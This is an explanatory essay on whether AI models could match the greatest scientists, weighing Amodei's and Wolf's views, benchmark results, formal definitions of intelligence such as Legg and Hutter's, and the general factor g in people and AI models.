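# Whether AI could replace the greatest scientists, and whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

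## The argument from test scores to great scientists

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now score higher than most people on many tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Some researchers and company heads conclude that AI will soon be able to do what the greatest scientists did, or that it already can. Some critics reply that there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could be ranked above Einstein. Others reply that Einstein's greatness took more than the ability to score very high on tests. Much of the dispute is therefore about what set scientists such as Newton and Darwin apart, and whether a test could have identified them. Psychologists and historians of science were debating those questions long before there were AI models to compare with people.

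The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument that it would transform science rests largely on the history of biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and he took this as a sign of skill rather than lucky searching. He thought the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented and creative researchers. He did not think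 intelligence was enough by itself, because cells grow at their own pace and particle physicists lack data. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he repeated the definition and expected AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, if the trend held.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, answered the first essay in March 2025 with *The Einstein AI model*. He had been a straight-A student who could predict what the examiners would ask, but when he began a PhD he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not come up with ideas that were not already in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He concluded that Newton and Einstein were not "scaled-up good students", and that you do not get a genius by extrapolating from the top 10% of a class. They dared to ask questions that went against everything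 they had learned, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre. Choosing or inventing a question, rather than answering one already posed, is commonly called problem-finding. Wolf argued that current AI training produces obedient students, and so a country of "yes-men on servers". Three months later, he told the *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, that asking the question is the hard part of science and that the answer is often obvious afterwards.

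Wolf's story shows that skill at exams isn't enough for research, which few people would dispute. He sometimes goes further and suggests that the skill gets in the way, and that he was no Einstein partly because he was good at school. As evidence he offers Edison's scornful teacher, the critics of the geneticist Barbara McClintock, and Einstein's failed first attempt at the Zurich entrance exam. These three anecdotes can't establish the stronger claim, because he picked people who went on to succeed. We would need to know how many great scientists were excellent pupils. Einstein's failure is also weak evidence because he sat the exam at sixteen, about two years below the usual age.

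Amodei and Wolf both use the gene-editing technique CRISPR as an example, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone proposed using it to edit genes at will. Amodei blames a shortage of intelligence and thinks smarter researchers would have made the connection years earlier, while Wolf thinks too few people were willing to ask what else CRISPR might be for. The delay fits either explanation. Since Amodei counts creativity as part of intelligence, the two may be closer than they sound. They still disagree about whether the ability to ask new questions rises along with the ability to answer old ones.

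### The argument in four premises

Neither of them sets the argument out step by step. To get from test scores to great scientists, it needs something like this:

1. Research ability can be ordered on one scale.
2. Benchmarks measure position on that scale.
3. The greatest scientists were great because they stood far out on it.
4. AI models now stand as far out, or further.

Therefore AI models could do what the greatest scientists did.

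A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models with each other or with humans. Percentiles are the familiar way to describe how extreme a score is. Someone at the 98th percentile scores higher than 98% of people. Percentiles work badly at the extremes, because the 99.9th and the 99.9999th look alike although people at the second are a thousand times rarer. Statisticians therefore prefer the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the average. Most IQ tests set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so a score of 130 is 2 SD above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of people score above that point, about one in 740 scores above 3 SD, about one in 32,000 above 4 SD, and about eight people in a world of eight billion above 6 SD. An outlier is a person or result far from the bulk of a distribution in some particular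 quantity. A scientist can be an outlier in the number of papers they publish, or in the impact of those papers, without being an outlier in test scores.

The conclusion follows only if the "because" in premise 3 means that being far out on the scale was enough by itself to produce the scientists' achievements. If they also needed the right decade, the right data and unusual stubbornness, an AI could match their position on the scale and still not do what they did.

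Premise 1 has fewer committed defenders than one might expect. Amodei writes of "pure intelligence", but a footnote to the phrase leaves open whether intelligence is one thing, a collection of separate abilities, or a set of abilities with a general factor behind them. His definition also goes field by field, so it could work without a single scale. The economist Noah Smith comes close to denying the premise in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that minds are "jagged". Chimpanzees, he says, have better working memory than people do, and the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man on where to get lunch. Smith still expects AI to transform science, because roughly human-level reasoning combined with a computer's speed and memory can take in an entire literature in minutes, which he thinks is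 enough to count as superintelligence. Someone can therefore reject premise 1 and still expect AI to transform science, but their case has to rest on something other than AI's rank on a single scale.

Wolf mainly attacks premise 2. The tests he names, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of very hard questions with definite answers that the examiners already know, like the exams he used to excel at. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) attacks the same premise with data on how AI performs in ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) defends the software benchmarks of METR, the non-profit evaluator where she works, as among the hardest and best available, though she warns against taking their exact numbers literally. Her claim does not defend premise 2 as it stands, because it concerns software and machine-learning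 engineering, not research ability in general.

Amodei comes closest to premise 3 when he says that the same few people make discovery after discovery. Wolf denies that premise outright. He concedes much of premise 4, since he already considered AI models excellent students and expected them to soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but neither view changed his mind about Einstein. Smith accepts premise 4 for speed, memory and breadth, but doubts that AI will ever far surpass people in judgement or taste.

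### Two senses of "replace"

An AI might replace a top scientist by doing the work that a living one does, such as picking projects, designing experiments and directing other people. Amodei has this in mind when he describes a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project set a stricter standard. They say a company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and use only AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026 all of them forecast that this would probably happen during 2027. They had moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Their definition relies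 on an employer's preference rather than a scale of intelligence. It covers only AI research, where experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for cells to grow.

The other sense is whether an AI could have made a past scientist's discovery from what people knew at the time. Wolf's examples, Copernicus and special relativity, are of this kind. This is harder to test because today's models were trained on texts that explain relativity. Wolf suggested testing them on a recent discovery that is not in their training data.

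An AI could succeed in one sense and fail in the other. Like most excellent human scientists, a system might run a productive laboratory for ten years without having an idea as important as Copernicus's. Another might work out relativity from the physics of 1904 and be hopeless at planning an animal experiment. Benchmark results are mostly evidence about whether an AI could do productive research, but people who cite them in arguments about Einstein are usually thinking of discoveries like his.

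### How far out AI models stood in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that humans could solve every game, while the leading AI models, as of March, scored below 1%. By mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*. That run used an adapter that carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to keep. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on that setup with 81.2%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*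 (OpenAI, 2026) had already described the effect of carrying reasoning over in July, for an earlier model. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapted run is arguably the fairer comparison with people, although its score reflects both the model and its surrounding software.

This comparison is with ordinary test-takers. The most direct figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, which reports that the model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The claim that humans solve everything may overstate what an individual can do. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, panels of experts solved all the tasks but the average test-taker scored 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That study had a little over 400 participants, and the best person in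 a group of that size is typically about 3 SD above the average. A comparison with such a group therefore can't show whether a perfect score belongs at 3 SD or at 6.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that somebody paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October of that year, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the figure for the next models in its table. Despite this very steep rise in thirteen months, the freelancers still did better on most projects, and they are competent professionals, not candidates for the best alive.

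METR also compares AI with professionals. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has doubled about every 3.6 months. This trend is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also don't all represent the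 same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizons are shorter in everyday work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal tasks, and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Of these tasks, this one comes closest to the ability Wolf finds missing, because designing an evaluation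 means deciding what is worth asking. Models have improved even here, where the bar is again a professional's level. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below" it.

None of the three benchmarks compares AI with the best people alive, but open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis do. The best mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved it in November. For mathematics, this is stronger evidence for premise 4 than any benchmark score. It can't be converted into a distance in SDs, though, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before then, so there is no spread of human results to measure against.

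## What it takes to rank minds on a single scale

Premise 1, that research ability can be ordered on one scale, is partly a claim about minds and partly a matter of logic. Ranking people by height is simple because height is one quantity. But research takes many abilities, such as remembering the literature, calculating, designing experiments and judging which results matter, and a person can be good at some and poor at others. So before asking where Einstein or an AI model ranks, we need to know when a set of scores produces a ranking.

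The one-dimensional view places all minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. This requires a total order, in which any two items either tie or one ranks higher, as with height. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. For example, your grandmother is an ancestor of both you and your cousin, but neither of you is an ancestor of the other. Scores on several tasks give only a partial order, based on dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

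### Dominance and weighting

Here are the scores of three imaginary AI systems on three tasks, with two ways of averaging them:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | 73 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 66.7 | 65 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 88 |

C dominates both A and B, so it comes first under any weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on how much each task counts. With equal weights B is ahead, but A is ahead if the first task counts for half the total and the third for a fifth. If the first two tasks count equally, A leads whenever the third makes up less than about 29% of the total. How much the third task should count depends on what we want the systems for, so we can't work it out from the scores. Whenever neither of two systems dominates the other, putting enough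 weight on a task that one of them does better will put that one first.

Averages also depend on how examiners mark. If they marked the third task more leniently, so that 20 became 40 and 70 became 75, A would overtake B even with equal weights, by 70 to 68.3, although the order on each task would be unchanged. C would still beat both. Dominance is therefore much more robust than an average, but it gets rarer as the number of tasks grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems did better on each task, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three tasks, but only once in 512 times with ten. Abilities tend to go together, at least in people, so dominance is more common than that.

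Like A and B, two real AI models can each do better than the other on a different measure. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on the firm's overall index. On its test of factual knowledge, however, Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Argon on only 4%. Someone who needs a model that rarely guesses might reasonably prefer Argon. The guessing rate isn't a pure measure of ability, though, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0%.

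An average can also hide where a system fails. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes two models with the same average, one of which fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The difference matters for science, because a physicist would gladly work with a colleague who couldn't count the letters in a word but could solve problems that defeated everyone else. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence. By generality they mean how well and how predictably a model performs across a range of tasks. This avoids some arguments about the word "intelligence", but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide which count as hard.

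### A formula for universal intelligence

One way out would be to find weights that aren't a matter of opinion. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt. They started from an informal definition, on which intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards, from a coin-guessing game to chess. Their formula is:

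Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

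Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. The "correct" next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects the world to be simple will do well in the environments with the most weight.

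The formula gives every agent a number, so it ranks them all on one scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards after which observations would rank above it. It is much less clear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter thought the human brain might be too specialised for processing the senses to score far above some learning algorithms. Nobody can check, since no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

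The "no free lunch" theorem implies that all algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they weight problems unequally. They are right, but their ranking therefore depends entirely on the weights, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

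A more technical difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Describing chess might take only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for it, but thousands in another. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a "reference machine". Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for simple machines and highly intelligent agents.

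Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter constructed machines that give most of the weight to a world where any agent that departs from a chosen course of action never gets a reward again. The chosen course can be anything a computer could follow, including doing nothing. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original measure, can score close to the bottom. Requiring a "natural" machine, for instance one with a short translation into some standard language, still leaves someone to choose the standard. An earlier attempt to derive a natural machine from mathematics alone had failed.

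Nobody would seriously propose measuring intelligence with such a rigged machine, but the result shows that mathematics alone doesn't determine the weights. It doesn't show that sensible weightings give different answers about whether people are more intelligent than worms. Anyone who ranks minds by a single number has to judge which tasks matter, and should be able to defend that judgement.

Leike and Hutter also proved that if every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave identically up to some point and then act differently, one world rewards the first agent forever for its choice and gives the second nothing, and another world does the opposite. So an AI that surpassed Einstein at all of physics would still lose to him in a world that rewarded whatever Einstein happened to do next. That world is contrived, but the result means that "better at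 everything" is always short for "better at everything on some list". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more practical example: even AIXI would drive worse than Google's self-driving system, which starts out knowing about our world, though Google's system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that performance is the right thing to add up. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it had met before. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

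His reason is that developers can make a program more skilled by training it on more data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. When a person plays a game superbly, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. We can't infer this about a machine that had practically unlimited practice.

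Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to measure every mind on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people at running, swimming and throwing, their results would correlate, and we could reasonably describe a general factor of fitness, but that would not mean a fit person could cope with the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. On this view, a single number can make sense only within a stated range of tasks, such as the ones people care about.

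By Chollet's definition, an AI could know more physics than any physicist and still be less intelligent than most of them, if it needed far more material to learn it. A laboratory that needs results has little reason to care how its AI acquired its skills. Legg and Hutter would similarly count even a gigantic table of stored answers as intelligent if it performed well in enough environments. But at the frontier of a science, there may be very little material to learn from. Einstein had no large collection of worked examples of how to replace Newton's physics. Efficient learning should therefore matter more in that kind of work than in an exam.

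Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles to measure intelligence as he defined it, and the later ARC-AGI tests grew out of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. The same doubt applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

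The best-known picture of the one-dimensional view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2008 he argued that people exaggerate the distance between a village idiot and Einstein because they rarely compare either with anything else. On a line that also included a mouse and a chimpanzee, he put the two humans at almost the same point, with a vast empty space beyond Einstein. He reasoned that the two humans' brains share the same design, perhaps with some minor tuning, while human and chimpanzee brains differ much more in design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

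The picture was meant to show that human differences are small compared with the range of possible minds. Many readers also took it as a prediction of how quickly AI would improve. If the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale, an AI that reached the village idiot's level should pass Einstein's soon afterwards, perhaps within days or months.

Language models instead spent years at levels that looked roughly human. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long it would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that the delay so far was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. In the forum debate that followed, some people thought the picture had been wrong from the start, because people with very similar brains differ enormously in what they can do. Others replied that the picture has no time axis and that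 its main point was the space above Einstein. They said a slow climb through the human range is no evidence about that space. Some blamed the slowness on the fact that language models learn by imitating writing on the internet, far more of which is ordinary than brilliant. One participant suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with immense knowledge.

The two sides were partly talking about different quantities. Two brains can be nearly identical in design and still produce work of very different value, just as a small difference in speed separates an Olympic champion from a runner nobody has heard of. The question about time is harder to settle because the scale has no units. The years between models measure the pace of engineering, and nobody knows how much of the scale a year should cover.

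Current models are also hard to place on the line between the village idiot and Einstein. Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet freelancers still do better than it on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and no single point on the line fits both facts. Most great mathematicians would also make poor animators or architects, but mainly because they have never practised, whereas the models have trained on an enormous amount of material about nearly every trade.

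### Strange intelligence

Two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think we should stop ranking minds on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no person shows. Even within one field, it can follow a brilliant answer with a mistake that hardly any human would make. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of minds that work like ours.

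Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is the weighting problem on a much larger scale. To give a mind one number, we would have to divide all mental work into types of task, weight the types and combine the results. If one such model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different figure. A real general ability behind performance on all tasks could help to settle the weights, but they doubt that one exists even in people. Psychologists study this partly empirical question with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding common dimensions behind many test scores. The argument about machines doesn't depend on the answer, because even if IQ scores correlate with broader abilities in humans, an AI could have the scores without the abilities.

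Their view also poses a problem for sceptics, because a bizarre mistake shows that an AI has a blind spot but little about what else it can do. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Some critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the programs responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

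Kelly (2017), a technology writer, made a similar case in *The AI Cargo Cult* before modern language models existed. He argued that there is no ladder of intelligence, just as there is no ladder of evolution. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He predicted that AIs would exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He reasoned that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

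The animal examples are good evidence against a total order of minds, but the prediction is weaker. A general-purpose AI may well lose to specialised machines, but it could still surpass people, whose brains involve trade-offs too. One language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, which in 2017 would have taken several separate systems.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also go too far if they mean that a rival weighting can always overturn a ranking. The decathlon's points table is a convention, and a different one might change who wins the gold medal, but no reasonable table would put an unfit office worker ahead of the champion. The arbitrary choice of weights matters a great deal when each of two minds is better than the other at some important things, but hardly at all when one is far better at nearly everything.

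### When no weighting is needed

The best reply on behalf of premise 1 is that if AI became better than people at every relevant task, nobody would need to agree on how to weight the tasks, because every weighting would rank AI higher. This reply came up in an online argument about pictures like Yudkowsky's. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write Python and speak dozens of languages, but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One reader answered that a newer model had just managed the task. Another agreed that abilities were uneven, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If so, a single line would describe the change well enough.

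Being better at "almost everything" falls short of dominance, but it may be close enough for many purposes. Suppose an AI beats a scientist by 10 points on 99 tasks and loses by 50 points on the hundredth. The scientist has the higher weighted average only if that one task carries more than a sixth of the total weight, which would be an odd weighting for most jobs.

For great discoveries, it might make sense to rank minds by their weakest relevant ability rather than their average. An average assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, but if a discovery needs several abilities at once, the weakest one sets the limit. A physicist in 1905 who calculated ten times faster than Einstein, but never thought to question whether time was the same for everyone, would not have arrived at relativity.

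The original argument needs only the claim that AI does at least as well as the greatest scientists on every task their work required, not a total order of minds. This version has no weights, so objections about arbitrary weights don't apply, but it does need a complete list of tasks. An AI that came first on every benchmark would outperform people on the tasks in those benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. Wolf complained that the benchmark tasks don't include choosing the question. Two people could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether AI could match Einstein, because only one of them thinks the benchmarks include the decisive tasks.

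The human data is also incomplete. Living scientists can take the same tests as an AI, but we can only guess how Newton, Darwin and Einstein would have done. We have their results for only one kind of task, which is making the discoveries they made.

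## The general factor in people and in AI models

The choice of weights would matter much less if whoever did well on one kind of test also did well on the others. This is roughly true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that they all depended on a single general ability, which he called g. Psychologists have repeatedly found the same pattern since then. It is the best evidence that intelligence can be measured on one scale, and several researchers have recently found an even stronger pattern of this kind in AI models.

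### From a table of scores to a factor

The method starts with a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. We rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, which puts a vocabulary test and a memory test in the same units. Then we calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

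Next we look for the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the test-takers out as much as possible. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or we could increase the spread just by choosing bigger weights. The best weights are the first eigenvector of the table of correlations. Statisticians call the resulting sum the first principal component, and its variance (the square of its SD) is the first eigenvalue. Each of the K rescaled tests has a variance of 1, so their total variance is K, and the component's share of it is the eigenvalue divided by K.

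If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are all equal, at 1/√K. The K tests each contribute 1 to the variance and the K(K − 1) pairings each contribute r, so the first eigenvalue is:

(1/K) × [K + K(K − 1)r] = 1 + (K − 1)r

If every pair of 12 tests correlates at 0.79, the first eigenvalue is 9.69, or 81% of the total variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports nearly the same result for AI models, where 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 had a first eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4%. The high percentage therefore restates the correlations, and it would be the same whatever had caused them.

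The share also depends on the number of tests, as the formula shows:

| Correlation between tests | Share with 4 tests | Share with 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.35 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.56 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.79 | 84% | 81% |

Factor analysis in the strict sense divides each test's variance into a part shared with other tests and a part unique to that test, and is used to explain only the shared part. The percentage of shared variance that a factor explains is therefore not comparable with the percentage of total variance that a component explains.

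Analysts must also decide how many factors to keep. One popular rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. A stricter method, parallel analysis, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. In Zhu's data the second eigenvalue was 0.91, compared with up to 1.57 in random tables, so only one factor remained. Other studies of language models found three factors or eight, partly because they used different rules.

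### Is g a cause or a summary?

Among people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). With 12 tests, that corresponds to correlations between tests of about 0.35 to 0.56. Krakauer also cites evidence that g doesn't depend much on which tests psychologists choose. The g scores from independently assembled sets of tests correlate above 0.95. People with higher g also tend to do better at school and at work, and to be healthier. But the first component leaves roughly half the variance unexplained, so two people with the same g can have quite different strengths.

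None of this establishes what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed processing speed or a particular network in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the correlations could arise without any general ability, if each test used many small mental processes and shared some of them with other tests. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will have about 250 in common, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 54% of the variance, in the middle of the human range, even though probably none of the 1,000 processes would be used in all twelve.

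A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that mental abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child who knows more words gets more out of books, and learns more words from them. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) explain in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* that if mutualism is right, tests should become more closely tied to g as children develop. They didn't find this in their data on 17,979 American children, who were tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests' ties to g stayed about the same, while most subject-specific abilities came to matter more. That counts against mutualism at those ages, though the theory could still be right about younger children.

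If g is a single cause, anything that raised it would improve performance on every test. If it is a summary of test scores, it is like a stock-market index, which goes up when most companies do well but doesn't make them do well. You can rank people by g without knowing which it is. Ranking machines this way is riskier, because a machine may have neither the processes nor the childhood that produce the correlations between people's test scores.

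### Whether g matters less at the top

The argument about Einstein concerns the top of the scale, where g may explain less. Spearman found weaker correlations between abilities in typically developing children than in children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw ‘g’ a Curve* offers a possible explanation, which treats g as a kind of fuel for all the other abilities. When fuel is short, they all suffer, but when there is plenty, performance depends more on specific abilities.

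The effect is not large. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an analysis of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the pupils into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analyzed each group's results on seven other tests. The first component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. When they divided the pupils by spatial or numerical ability instead, the gap was 5 to 7 percentage points.

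*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research. On average, correlations between tests fell as ability rose, and the effect hardly changed over the century. Individual studies don't always find it. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the low-ability group at every age, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

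Illness, boredom or confusion about the language of a test could also explain the pattern. Someone affected in this way will do badly on all the tests at once. Such people end up among the low scorers, where they make the tests look more closely related than they are. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in a simulation that this alone could produce the pattern. They didn't show how much of the pattern in real studies it accounts for, and the law probably holds to some extent, given how many studies agree.

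Still, a comparison of the better and worse halves of a school population is weak evidence about people who are one in a million. If the trend continued that far, a g score would be least informative about the people the argument is about, and two outstanding physicists would differ mainly in their particular strengths.

### One scale for AI models

We can apply the same method to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks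 and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, a larger share than the general factor accounts for in people.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have used this regularity to put models and benchmarks on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit higher should score 73%, and a model two units higher 88%. A computer searches for the values that best fit the known results, 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings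 of model and benchmark had a score, but the scale can still compare models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

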